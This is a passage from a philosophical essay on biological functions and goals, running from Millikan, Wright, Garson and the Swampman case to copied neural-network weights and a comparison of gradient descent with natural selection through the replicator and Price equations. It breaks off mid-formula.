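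Godfrey-Smith thinks Cummins can allow for malfunction by comparing a part with others of its type. If other hearts pump and this one can't, it is malfunctioning. Millikan's article contains two answers to this sort of proposal. One is that the typical member of a type may fail. Perhaps most mating displays don't attract a mate, but attracting one is still their biological purpose. The other is that the proposal doesn't explain what puts the broken item in the same type as the working ones. Resemblance isn't enough, because a piece of driftwood shaped like an oar isn't an oar.

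Her second answer is less secure than the first. Ron Amundson and George Lauder reply that anatomists identify organs by their form, not their historical functions. Common ancestry might also establish that a shrivelled lump is a heart, without reference to selection. But neither form nor ancestry establishes what the lump is supposed to do, and the mating display shows that we can't always find this out by looking at what most things of the same kind do.

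History also helps identify which conditions are normal for a disposition. A mouse is disposed to run from a cat, but not if it is underwater or has just swallowed cyanide. Millikan argues that normal conditions can't be the average conditions for mice. If someone threw every mouse except one into outer space, the last mouse's main disposition under "normal" conditions would be to explode. Normal conditions can't be the best conditions for a mouse either, because those would include a world without cats. She suggests looking at the conditions in which the dispositions of earlier mice actually helped them survive.

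This lets the historical theorist answer the problem of the moth and the street lamp, which was a difficulty for Bedau. If steering by light helped earlier moths find their way under a night sky, then a night sky is part of the normal conditions for it. Flying into the lamp is a failure even if a city moth makes that kind of flight more often than any other.

### The marble's missing history

Millikan's article doesn't discuss marbles in bowls, but her definition clearly implies that when a round pebble rolls in a bowl, coming to rest at the bottom is not a proper function of the pebble or of its rolling. The rolling wasn't copied from the rolling of earlier pebbles, and no earlier pebble's arrival at the bottom of a bowl helps to explain why this one exists or why it rolls.

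Manufacturers keep making marbles round partly because round ones roll well, so rolling may be a proper function of the marble's shape. Settling at the bottom of a bowl is not, because that effect doesn't explain why manufacturers keep making marbles round. Even when a thing has the right kind of history, its only functions are the effects that explain why people or natural processes kept producing it.

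Wright and Millikan exclude the marble for different reasons. Wright's condition, which doesn't mention selection, requires only that the behaviour occur because of what it tends to bring about. The marble doesn't roll for that reason. Millikan's account requires copying and, as Godfrey-Smith describes it, a process of selection, and the marble's rolling involves neither. Millikan's extra requirements matter because some lifeless things, such as ice that stays in a crack because it holds the crack open, seem to meet Wright's condition for functions.

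A definition of function that requires copying may be too strict for learning within one lifetime. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that learning can give a state in an animal's brain the function of indicating something. Suppose a state occurs when food is near, and learning connects it to a movement for that reason. The state then controls the movement because of what it indicates, which fits Wright's formula. But Godfrey-Smith finds it very hard to see the state as a copy of earlier states that did the same job. Millikan disagrees that copying is too strict, claiming that her full definition covers learned behaviour.

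Neither account requires that the effect be good for anything. Bedau thinks the explanation must involve value, and elsewhere he distinguishes three ways it might. An effect may simply be good. It may be good and also explain why the thing is there. Or the thing may be there partly *because* the effect is good, as when someone chooses a tool after judging that it would be useful. Bedau puts biology in the second category. Fish have fins because fins help them swim, and swimming is good for fish, but its being good is not why natural selection favours fins. A historical theorist can accept all of this and deny only that the fin's function depends on swimming being good.

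### From functions to goals

A selected function need not be a goal. A moth's wing pattern may have the function of hiding the moth from birds, but the pattern has no goal. Wright's example of a behaviour whose function and goal differ was the way a kind of freshwater plankton changes depth over the course of the day. He held that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around the plankton roughly constant, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. The amount of oxygen in the water normally varies with the sunlight, so by keeping the light constant the plankton usually keep their oxygen supply constant too.

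Wright pointed out that experiments with artificial light can reveal the plankton's goal. Suppose a lamp makes the water brighter before the oxygen has had time to change. If the plankton move until the light is back at its usual level, they are correcting for light, since plankton correcting for oxygen would stay where they were. Under Nagel's account, this is the kind of test to use, and it requires no knowledge of the plankton's past. The claim about function does depend on the past. On a historical reading, the plankton have this response because it kept their ancestors supplied with oxygen, and it would not have spread in water where light and oxygen were unrelated.

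The plankton example is awkward for Wright's formula. In natural conditions the plankton's movement tends to bring about both constant light and constant oxygen. If "because" refers to past selection, the formula seems to make oxygen the goal. If "because" refers to what controls the movement now, light is the better candidate. But the marble's position also controls its movement, so on that reading the formula might no longer exclude the marble.

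A historical theorist can avoid this dilemma by counting both means and ends as selected effects. The plankton's ancestors kept their oxygen steady by keeping their light steady, so the effect on light also helps explain why the response spread. The response then has at least two selected effects, and something other than selection history has to determine which of them is the goal.

Enç and Adams (1992), in *Functions and Goal Directedness*, treat having a function and being goal-directed as parallel, in that neither depends only on what a system is now disposed to do. Two systems could therefore respond identically in every situation even if only one is goal-directed. If they are right, a test with a lamp can show what goal the plankton would have if their behaviour were goal-directed, but it can't by itself show that the behaviour is goal-directed.

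If the system's present mechanism already accounts for every movement it makes, what could such a property explain? Enç and Adams answer that the property changes how we classify the thing to be explained, and doesn't work through a special causal mechanism. A hare escapes by running and a squid by squirting water, and an account of the muscles involved would show little in common between them. Calling both movements escapes puts them in one class and lets us generalise about it.

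The parallel gives history a role in goals as well as functions, but hearts and wing patterns show that a selected effect isn't enough for a goal. The plankton, unlike hearts and wing patterns, also show behaviour by the whole organism that is plastic and persistent with respect to the effect. For the effect to be a goal, selection must have kept the organism's way of correcting its course because the corrections brought the effect about. If means count as goals, constant light meets both the historical condition and the condition on present behaviour. Constant oxygen meets only the historical condition, because the plankton don't respond to changes in oxygen, and the marble's resting place meets only the condition on present behaviour.

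Some biologists use "goal" differently. Okasha notes that researchers who study animal minds often reserve "goal-directed" for behaviour caused by a mental representation of a goal, which plankton are unlikely to have. Evolutionary biologists often treat an organism's traits as means to an overall goal of surviving and reproducing, and oxygen matters more to that goal than light does. The combined requirement fits the older debate about systems that correct their course, which was over what the marble lacks.

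It also allows a behaviour to succeed in one respect and fail in another. If the lamp drives the plankton down to a depth with the right light but too little oxygen, the movement has reached its goal but failed to perform its function.

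## A leaking hose and an accidental duplicate: whether history is enough, and whether it is needed

Wright's formula for functions picks out things that are there because of what they do, but some accidents also fit that description. Boorse (1976), in *Wright on functions*, imagines a scientist whose equipment draws poisonous gas through a rubber hose. He notices a break in the hose, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The release of gas is a consequence of the break, and the break is still there because it releases gas, so both of Wright's conditions hold. But the break is damage, and it doesn't have the function of releasing gas.

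A defender of Wright might point out that ordinary wear made the break, and that the gas explains only why it has lasted. Requiring a function to explain how a thing first appeared would exclude the hose, but it would also exclude hearts and fins, because mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and selection then keeps the useful ones. A theory based on natural selection therefore can't dismiss an effect merely because it explains only why something has stayed.

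### Copies, crystals and a selfish gene

Millikan's copying requirement excludes the hose. This break wasn't copied from an earlier one, and no earlier release of gas helps explain why this hose has a break. The requirement also yields a sensible result for tools whose makers don't fully understand them. Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), who reject historical theories, describe toolmakers who copy the shape of a successful tool without knowing that the shape gives it balance. On Millikan's account, providing balance can still be a function of the shape, because balance made earlier tools work well enough for people to copy them.

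But some lifeless things also make copies. *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?* (Bedau 1991) describes a lifeless world in which crystals undergo natural selection. A crystal can grow by adding layers that repeat the pattern of the layers below, including any defects. When it breaks, the pieces can carry the same defects and grow in turn. If one pattern makes crystals grow and break up faster than another, it will become more common. The pieces count as copies by Millikan's test, since a different pattern in the parent crystal would have led to a different pattern in them. The earlier calculation about better-pumping hearts also applies unchanged to the crystals, yet nothing in their world seems to happen for the sake of anything else.

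Even in living things, copying and selection can favour an effect that biologists don't call a function. *Etiological Theories of Function* (Buller, 1998) discusses a gene in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* that disables sperm carrying the other version of the gene. A male with one copy would normally pass it to about half his offspring, but the gene is present in 95–99% of his working sperm. A male with two copies is sterile or dies before he can breed. Disabling the other sperm explains why the gene survives, so it is a selected effect. Godfrey-Smith therefore added the condition that a trait must contribute to the fitness of a larger system that contains it. This excludes the gene's effect on sperm, which doesn't benefit the fly.

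The added condition doesn't exclude the crystals. A pattern of defects is part of a crystal and helps it to multiply, much as a heart is part of an animal and helps it to breed. Bedau explains the difference by saying that nothing is good or bad for a crystal. A historical theorist who doesn't want to bring in value can restrict functions to living things, but would then need to explain why life matters if selection creates functions. The simplest option is to accept that the crystals' defects have functions. In that case, a history of copying and selection won't separate living systems from lifeless ones, although it still excludes a single marble in a bowl.

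### Persistence without copying

Requiring copies may also exclude too much. In a developing brain, some connections between nerve cells last while competing ones disappear. A connection can outlast the others because of what it does, without producing another like itself.

Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, therefore allows two ways for a trait to acquire a function. The trait's activity may have helped its bearers either reproduce more or last longer than others. As Roloff (2023) presents the argument, survival explains why a trait is present just as reproduction does, so a theory in which such explanations matter should include both.

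The danger is that lifeless things also outlast one another. In an example Garson takes from Kingsbury's *Learning and Selection* (2008), some stones on a beach are harder than others and so resist the waves for longer. After many years, most of the remaining stones are hard, and they are there because their hardness resisted erosion. Few people would say that the hardness is for resisting erosion.

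Garson excludes the stones by requiring that the longer survival occur within a population. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) defines a population in this sense as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Nerve connections that compete for the same place meet this condition. Stones that lie apart don't, because each would wear away at the same rate if the others were gone. But waves often roll stones against one another, and a hard stone can wear down a softer one, so the stones on such a beach may be a population.

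Marbles on a shaken tray allow a cleaner test. Suppose that the tray has 200 deep dips and 200 shallow ones, each holding one marble. Each shake has a 1% chance of throwing a marble out of a deep dip and a 10% chance of throwing it out of a shallow one. A marble that leaves its dip rolls off the tray without touching any others. After *n* shakes, the expected proportions still in place are

deep dips: 0.99ⁿ
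shallow dips: 0.90ⁿ

After 50 shakes, about 121 marbles remain in deep dips and one in a shallow dip. The marbles in deep dips have lasted because of where they sit. But no marble has affected another's chances of lasting, so they aren't a population, and Garson's condition excludes them.

If the dips are closer together, a marble thrown out of one can knock its neighbours off the tray. Each marble then affects the others' chances of remaining, although it still rolls in its dip under the same forces as before. Garson's condition no longer excludes the marbles. It also wouldn't exclude leaks like Boorse's if a factory had enough of them. Mechanics might mend the hoses that leak air but collapse beside those that leak poison, and each collapse would leave one fewer mechanic to mend the other hoses. The leaks would then affect one another's chances of lasting, and those that release poison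 would last longest.

A better reason to exclude the marbles is that the difference between them lies in their surroundings. Buller uses the philosopher Robert Brandon's point that selection requires different individuals to face a common environment. If one person lifts a chair and another fails to lift an identical chair bolted to the floor, this doesn't show that the first person is stronger. Similarly, a marble in a deep dip is no better at staying put than one in a shallow dip, because if they swapped places, their chances of staying put would swap too.

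But we can easily put the difference in the objects themselves. Suppose every dip is the same, and half hold marbles and half hold dice. A marble rolls back when a shake pushes it up the side, but a die stays where the shake leaves it, and a few more shakes take it over the edge. If dislodged objects also knock others off, the marbles and dice affect one another's chances in a common environment. After many shakes, most of the objects left are marbles, and they remain because they roll back to the bottom.

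These marbles meet Garson's condition and Brandon's. They also seem to meet the requirement for goals drawn from the plankton example, since they correct their course and were selected because doing so returned them to a particular state. So Garson's theory doesn't exclude all marbles, and adding plasticity and persistence to it doesn't help, because marbles have both.

One way to exclude the marbles is to require that past success helped to produce the disposition, not merely preserved the thing that has it. The shaking explains why the tray holds marbles and few dice, but each marble rolled back in the same way before the first shake. Copying can do more, because earlier successes help to produce new things with the same disposition, and small changes can build up over generations. Learning can also change how an individual behaves. But the requirement would also exclude a nerve connection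 that had its useful effect from the start and merely outlasted its rivals.

Nicholas Shea, whose 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* is about what gives mental states their content, limits persistence differently. He lists three processes that can stabilise a behaviour because of its results: natural selection, learning from feedback, and a contribution to the survival of the organism that produces it. A rat learns from feedback when it presses a lever more often after getting food. The third process, which the review *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea* also describes, covers an animal that is alive to search for food today because searching kept it alive yesterday. This process requires an organism but not a population, so the marbles are excluded. Shea also requires the system to produce the result from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, which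 is close to Nagel's plasticity and persistence.

Listing learning separately avoids having to treat it as a small-scale form of natural selection. Kingsbury concludes that some learning processes are selection processes, but many are not. A theory that required selection in every case would therefore imply that much of what animals learn has no function.

Another way to strengthen the historical account is to build something like a goal into it. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, requires that an item's function contribute to the "homestates" of whatever produced it. A homestate is a state that a system tends to reach partly because it adjusts to its circumstances, as a homing pigeon does after a wind blows it off course. This excludes Boorse's hose, because ordinary wear made the break and wear doesn't adjust to anything. But Capraru has to distinguish homestates from the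 other states that systems tend towards, including a marble's resting place, so excluding the hose this way requires a solution to the equilibrium problem.

### A man without a past

The opposite objection is that a thing with no history of selection could still have functions and goals. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, whom philosophers call Swampman, leaves the swamp, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

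Davidson thought that Swampman would have no thoughts at first and that his sounds would mean nothing. For example, Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends because he has never met them. Millikan had described a similar duplicate in 1984, and she compares the two cases in *On Swampkinds* (1996). Davidson was concerned with the duplicate's missing personal past, while Millikan was more concerned with its missing evolutionary past.

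If functions and goals require either kind of past, Swampman has neither when he first appears. His heart moves blood, but pumping isn't its function. If he walks around a chair and picks up a glass of water, he isn't aiming at the water, even though Davidson would be if he did the same thing. And if Davidson's heart had a leaking valve, Swampman's would leak too, but there would be nothing wrong with it. Millikan accepts these consequences. In her view, thinking is no more the function of Swampman's brain than making good soup for cannibals is, and his organs work neither properly nor improperly except relative to an observer's interests.

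Most people would naturally say that Swampman's heart is for pumping. This troubles Neander more than Millikan, because Neander's definition is meant to capture biologists' concept of function. In the article "Swampcow", which Millikan discusses, Neander points out that biologists define a species by ancestry. An animal that matched a cow in every molecule but had no parents would not be a cow, however natural it would be to call it one. If species membership can depend on the past, perhaps a heart's function can too. But this comparison only shows that a biological category can be historical. Millikan adds that anyone who appeals to how biologists use a word must also show that the dispute isn't merely verbal.

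Her own argument is about which things belong in the same science. She calls a group a real kind if people can learn about some members by studying others, and there is a reason this works. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one frog, because frogs have copied genes and have faced similar pressures in similar places. Humans are a real kind for the same sort of reason. Swampman resembles Davidson because their molecules have the same arrangement. One could learn from Swampman that Davidson is tall and speaks French with an accent, which one couldn't learn by examining some other human.

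Davidson therefore belongs to two real kinds, but Swampman and other humans don't share one. We can infer that Swampman probably salivates, because humans do, Davidson is human, and Swampman matches Davidson. Millikan grants that this inference is sound, but argues that it works only because Swampman matches one particular human, not because of any real connection between him and humans in general.

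This is a good reason to deny that Swampman is human, but it doesn't settle whether he has goals. Millikan accepts that some real kinds, such as gold, are unified by what their members are made of now. A torpedo and a woodpecker have no common ancestor, yet people group them as goal-directed. A follower of Nagel will say that their present organisation explains why they are alike, and Swampman has the same organisation as Davidson. The two sides were already arguing about whether goal-directed systems form a kind like gold or a kind like frogs.

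Millikan's other argument, about what Swampman's thoughts could refer to, is a stronger objection to accounts based on present behaviour. Suppose someone says that Swampman is thinking of Davidson's wife because he is disposed to respond to her in the right way. He would respond in the same way to her sister Elise if he saw Elise from a distance in the garden, or to a stranger in Australia who looked exactly like Davidson's wife. He would also fail to respond to his supposed wife if she wore a good enough disguise. We can call some of these responses mistakes only if we choose which conditions count. Millikan thinks Davidson's past settles this for him, but Swampman has no past, and she finds no principled way to choose the conditions for him.

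The same difficulty arises for his goals. If Swampman walks towards Elise, has he failed to reach his wife or succeeded in reaching someone who looks like her? As with the marble on the track with two dips, experiments could rule out some descriptions of his goal, but others would always fit. This is a reason to think that Swampman's goals are less definite than Davidson's, but not that he has none, because some descriptions, such as that he is trying to reach the garden shed, would still be wrong.

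Millikan also wonders, half seriously, whether Swampman is possible. Biologists object that large molecules such as haemoglobin form only through long series of reactions in the right order, not whenever the right ingredients collide. Physics seems to allow a body to form out of a swamp if every particle in a decaying body reverses its motion. But the resulting man's bodily processes would run backwards, with his cells growing younger and food returning from his blood to his stomach. These objections make Swampman even less likely than he seemed, but a definition of goals should still give an answer for unlikely cases, and one can describe an accidental duplicate whose processes run forwards.

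Richmond, in *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, defends the use of Swampman without claiming that he belongs to any real kind. He imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which one they have. Both groups could use the same methods, build the same models of how their subject remembers things or finds his way around, and predict his behaviour equally well. Richmond compares the thought experiment to studies in which researchers show frogs or toads cardboard shapes to find out which features of prey trigger an attack. These studies work even though the cardboard isn't real prey. Similarly, imagining Swampman, who has no past, can show whether explanations of memory depend on the past, even if he doesn't really remember anything.

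Richmond limits his conclusion to explanations that use mental representations, and grants that history matters for explaining how a brain evolved. His argument extends fairly easily to goals if we attribute them to predict what something will do next. It has less force if we attribute them to identify faults. Both groups of scientists could predict how a leaking valve would affect their subject's blood pressure, but their predictions would be just as good if leaking were the valve's function.

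A compromise view holds that Swampman soon acquires a history. Once his heart has kept him alive for a morning, its pumping helps explain why he still exists, which is the third process on Shea's list. He also begins to learn from the results of what he does. This makes the verdict less shocking, but it means that he could lack a goal when he crosses a room at dawn and have one when he crosses it in exactly the same way at noon. Richmond adds that if a morning of learning and survival is enough, it is unclear why theories of representation also need millions of years of evolution.

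### Functions that depend on the future

Bigelow and Pargetter object to historical theories with a larger version of Swampman. They imagine a world exactly like this one except that it came into existence by chance five minutes ago. Teeth in that world chew food and hearts pump blood, but on a historical theory none of them has a function. Bigelow and Pargetter think that functions shouldn't depend on whether the theory of natural selection happens to be true.

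Bigelow and Pargetter propose that a trait has a function when it gives a creature "a survival-enhancing propensity" in its natural habitat. A propensity is a tendency to do something in the right circumstances. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a bee's sting has a function even if the bee never uses it. On this view, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping from the start, and a new mutation that helps an animal survive has a function before selection has acted on it.

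Bigelow and Pargetter also use the historical theory's own examples against it. Among the many traits in nature, some must have lasted through a long series of lucky accidents. They think nobody would say such a trait has a function, and that a history of survival matters only when it reveals a standing propensity. If so, the propensity could give the trait its function without the history. A historical theorist can reply that an unrepeated series of accidents isn't selection for any effect of the trait, so the trait has no function on the historical theory either.

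One problem with the propensity theory is that it counts lucky benefits as functions. The sound of a heartbeat helps doctors diagnose disease, so it now increases people's chances of survival. Bigelow and Pargetter reply that the sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping and would be there whether or not doctors listened to it. They suggest that a more careful version of the theory might exclude such benefits, but they don't provide one. Excluding them because they don't explain why the sound is there would come close to Wright's first condition.

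Malfunction is a harder problem for the theory. A heart that can't pump doesn't improve anyone's chances of survival, so under this definition pumping is not its function. Bigelow and Pargetter can explain why a healthy organ keeps its function when other organs fail, since it would help if the others were working. They can't explain as well why an organ that is itself broken would keep its function.

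The idea of a natural habitat also brings back some of the history that the account was meant to avoid. On this account, when a creature's environment changes suddenly, people at first still treat the old environment as its natural habitat. An organ's natural habitat is a body with healthy organs typical of the species. Swampman belongs to no species and has never lived anywhere. If he had formed on the Moon, his lungs would not have helped him survive there. To say that his lungs are for breathing, one would have to explain why the Earth is his natural habitat even though he has never been there.

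Bence Nanay's theory deals with malfunction more easily. In Capraru's summary, a trait has the function of producing an effect if producing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. A damaged heart would help the organism if it pumped, so pumping is still its function. But hair would also help the organism if it could make food from sunlight, and making food is not a function of hair. The theory therefore needs a limit on which possibilities count. Nanay also holds in *A Modal Theory of Function* that the function we attribute to a trait depends on what we are trying to explain. This makes it harder to say that a heart would have had its function if nobody had ever studied it.

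On the organisational view, a part has a function when it helps maintain the system that maintains it, so Swampman's heart also gets a function almost at once. Capraru objects that some functions don't maintain any such system. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* changes the behaviour of infected mice in a way that spreads the parasite to new hosts. The change doesn't help the mouse survive or preserve the combination of mouse and parasite. Its function is apparently to spread the parasite, which is easy to explain by what the change did for earlier parasites.

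### Copied weights and lucky numbers

Neural networks provide a version of Swampman without the biological difficulties. Suppose training produces a network that steers a small vehicle towards a light, even when someone turns the vehicle round or puts an obstacle in its way. An engineer copies the weights into a second vehicle. The weights in a third vehicle come from a random number generator, which by chance produced exactly the same numbers. Since their weights and design are the same, the second and third vehicles respond in the same way to every input.

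The match is extremely unlikely for a network of any substantial size. If the network has a million weights of 16 bits each, there are 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of weights, a number with about 4.8 million digits. But a very simple network might have only four weights of eight bits each, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible sets. An ordinary computer could generate that many in a short time, so accidental duplicates of very small networks could really occur.

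However, the way someone finds the duplicate can give it a history. If the engineer generates billions of sets and keeps the one that matches the trained network, the numbers in the third vehicle depend on the trained ones, because she would have kept a different set if training had produced different weights. This comes close to copying in Millikan's sense. If she instead tries each set in a vehicle and keeps the one that gets the vehicle to the light, she is selecting it for what it does. The true counterpart of Swampman is a set of numbers that she generates once and installs without comparing or testing it.

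Historical theorists will treat the copied weights differently from the accidental ones if training gave the original network the right kind of history. On Wright's formula, the second vehicle steers as it does because such steering tends to bring vehicles to the light, and this tendency helped shape the weights that the engineer copied. No such tendency helps explain the numbers in the third vehicle. Millikan's test for copying also separates the two vehicles, because if the original's weights had been different, the second vehicle's would have been different too, but the random number generator would still have given the third vehicle the same numbers.

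For Garson, the copy has a selected function only if the steering helped the original or its predecessors outlast or outbreed others, so his verdict depends on whether training involves a population. Buller defends a weaker historical theory that doesn't require rivals. He argues that some traits of body chemistry may never have varied among animals facing the same environment, so there was no selection for them, but these traits helped animals breed and so were passed on. By analogy, if engineers kept copying a network because it steered well, steering could be its function even if they never had another network to choose from. On either theory, the accidental weights have no function when they first appear.

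Learning from feedback, one of the three processes on Shea's list, could have stabilised the original vehicle's steering. The second vehicle has done no learning itself, so a theorist who wants it to have the same function must let copies inherit the results of learning. The third vehicle has nothing to inherit. Swampman begins to acquire a history as soon as his heart keeps him alive, but the third vehicle's weights are fixed and would last whether or not it reached the light. Unless training continues or people start to keep the weights because they work, the vehicle could run for years without gaining a function in any of Shea's three ways.

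Accounts based on present or future behaviour treat the two vehicles alike. Both are plastic and persistent with respect to reaching the light, so Nagel would have to count both or neither as goal-directed. Bigelow and Pargetter suggest that an artefact has a function when people now tend to select it for some effect. If people want a vehicle that finds lights, both vehicles have that function. Anyone who could test the weights on every input wouldn't need to know where they came from to predict how the vehicles will behave.

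Knowing where the weights came from is more useful to someone who can't test everything. If an engineer knows only that the second vehicle's weights were copied from a network trained to find lights, she has some reason to expect it to find a light in a new room. She has no such reason if she knows only that the third vehicle's weights were generated at random. She could make the same prediction after learning that they match the trained weights, but this would be like inferring that Swampman salivates because he matches Davidson.

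The disagreement is clearer when the copy is damaged. Suppose a copying error changes one weight, so that the second vehicle circles the light at a distance of a metre and returns to this circle whenever something pushes it away. A historical theorist can say that it is failing to do what the original's steering was selected for. If the random number generator had happened to produce the same altered weights, the third vehicle would circle in the same way, but on this view it would not be failing at anything. Nagel's tests would identify the circle as the end state of both vehicles. Someone who bought either vehicle to find lights could call it defective, but that standard would come from the buyer's purpose.

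## A two-action learner: whether gradient descent is a form of selection

The historical verdicts on copied weights assumed that training can supply the right kind of history. A learner with one weight and two actions is enough to examine that assumption. On each turn it chooses action A with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−w))

and otherwise chooses B. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns nothing. When the weight *w* is 0, the two actions are equally likely, and a higher weight makes A more likely.

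After each action, a standard reinforcement learning rule multiplies the reward by the rate at which the logarithm of that action's probability rises with *w*, and adds the result to *w*. The rate is 1 − p for A and −p for B. With a step size of 1, choosing A at w = 0 adds 1 × 0.5, which raises *w* to 0.5 and p to about 0.62. Choosing B adds 0 × (−0.5), which leaves *w* unchanged. The two actions are equally likely at w = 0, so the average step is 0.25. The expected reward is p, which rises with *w* at the rate p(1 − p), also 0.25 at w = 0. The rule therefore follows the gradient on average, although each individual step from w = 0 is either 0.5 or 0.

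Now suppose a teacher supplies the correct answer, A. In this supervised version the loss is −ln p, and a gradient step adds 1 − p to the weight. From w = 0 it adds 0.5, just as a rewarded A did, but the learner doesn't have to choose anything first. Even if it did choose, and chose B, the step would still be 0.5. Large language models begin their training this way. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), the model estimates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and training then makes the one that came next more probable.

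The difference matters most when A is rare. At w = −4.6, the learner chooses A about 1% of the time. A supervised step immediately adds 0.99 to w. The reinforcement learner learns nothing until it happens to choose A, which takes about 100 turns on average, and then it gets the same increase.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always require trying actions, though. If a program already has the rewards for both actions, it can calculate the average step of 0.25 directly. Researchers call this the all-actions version.

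### Mutation and selection on the same weight

A program can also train the weight by trial and error, without calculating a gradient. It adds a small random number to *w*, compares the expected reward before and after, and keeps or discards the change based on the comparison.

Suppose the random number is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The program always keeps a change that raises the expected reward. If a change lowers the expected reward by *d*, the program keeps it with probability e^(−2d). At w = 0, a change of −0.1 lowers the expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.475, so the program keeps it about 95% of the time. The average change is therefore about (0.1 − 0.0951)/2, or 0.0024. A gradient step with a step size of 0.01 would add 0.0025 to w.

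Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove a general version of this result. If mutations have variance σ² and a change that raises the loss by d is kept with probability e^(−βd), the weights on average follow gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. In the example, β is 2 and σ² is 0.01, which gives the step size of 0.01. A stricter program that rejects every harmful change also moves along the gradient on average, but its speed doesn't depend on how steep the slope is.

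The proof assumes that each weight receives an independent random change drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, that these changes are very small, and that the loss depends only on the weights. For the two-action learner, the last assumption means that the program compares expected rewards. If it judged each mutation by a single choice of action, it would often keep or reject mutations by chance.

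The match is also between averages. In the example, a single mutation is about forty times as large as the average movement, so one run can stray far from the path of gradient descent. Whitelam and colleagues trained a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs scattered around the gradient path, but the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it. They found a similar match in a network with 7,489 weights and biases. When the mutations were large enough, the average no longer matched gradient descent, although the networks could still learn.

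A breeding population can behave the same way under further conditions. In a population of 100, a new mutation that makes no difference has a 1% chance of eventually spreading to everyone. A slightly helpful one has a better chance, and for very small effects the increase is proportional to the benefit. So if each mutation spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one arises, the population also moves up the gradient on average. These conditions leave out much of real evolution, in which populations split into species, the best trait can depend on what other animals are doing, and animals learn during their lives.

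### The replicator equation

Evolutionary theorists have a standard equation for how the proportions of different types in a population change. In the replicator equation, a type's share grows in proportion to its present share and to the difference between its own success and the average. If a share p of the population is type A, with success r_A, and the rest is type B, with success r_B, the equation becomes

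dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

One form of gradient training gives exactly this equation. The natural gradient corrects for the fact that the same change in a weight can have a large or small effect on behaviour. It divides the ordinary gradient by the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the action probabilities respond to the weight, which for this learner is p(1 − p). The ordinary gradient is p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B), so after the division *w* rises at the rate r_A − r_B. Each small rise in *w* raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives the replicator equation. Without the correction, the factor p(1 − p) appears twice:

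dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]²(r_A − r_B)

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes the ordinary version as a "warped" replicator equation. With rewards of 1 and 0, p takes about 9.2 units of time to rise from 1% to 99% under the replicator equation, and about 216 under the ordinary gradient. The better-pumping heart followed the replicator equation. Since *w* is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the heart's 5% advantage raised the corresponding weight by about 0.049 in each generation, so the rise from 1% to 99% took about 9.2/0.049, or roughly 190, generations.

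Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) show in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* how the extra factor can slow learning when circumstances change. Their learner wins a round by matching its opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time tails becomes the better choice, the learner rarely plays it, so the ordinary gradient raises the probability of tails very slowly. When they added a third action that always lost, the learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall of a learner based on a relative of the replicator equation stayed nearly constant.

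Some learning rules that use only the results of actions tried also lead to the replicator equation. Suppose that after each choice, the chosen action's probability moves towards 1 by the remaining distance times the reward times a small constant α. Choosing A, which happens with probability p, raises p by αr_A(1 − p). Choosing B, which happens with probability 1 − p, lowers p by αr_B p. The average change in p is therefore αp(1 − p)(r_A − r_B). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a 1997 theorem of this kind by Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin, and notes that the replicator equation is the limit of such learning as the steps shrink.

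### The Price equation

A more general comparison uses the Price equation, which George Price introduced in evolutionary biology in 1970. It divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

Here *s* is a member's trait and ω is its new share of the population divided by its old share. The first term, a covariance, is positive if members with more of the trait increase their share. The second term measures changes in the trait itself.

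In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) apply this equation to the reinforcement learning of language models by treating each prompt-response pair as a member of a population. In the two-action learner, let *s* be 1 for A and 0 for B. If rewarding A raises p from 0.5 to 0.62, ω is about 1.24 for A and 0.76 for B. The covariance is 0.12, which equals the rise in p. The second term is zero because *s* is still 1 for A and 0 for B after training.

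Soubki and colleagues also tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training question came with a hint, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half the training hints were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. Estimates from the Price equation closely matched the change. This match shows that they could estimate the covariance accurately from samples, but it is not evidence that training is a form of selection, because the equation is true by the definition of ω.

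In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) uses the Price equation to connect selection in a population with changes to a single set of weights. If many two-action learners have weights that vary slightly around 0, and each leaves copies in proportion to its expected reward, the average weight rises by the variance of the weights multiplied by the slope of relative success. The average expected reward is 0.5 and rises by 0.25 per unit of weight, so the slope of relative success is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. With a variance of 0.02, the average weight rises by 0.01. A gradient step with a step size of 0.04 would raise a single learner's weight by the same amount.

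Frank's general formula is

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

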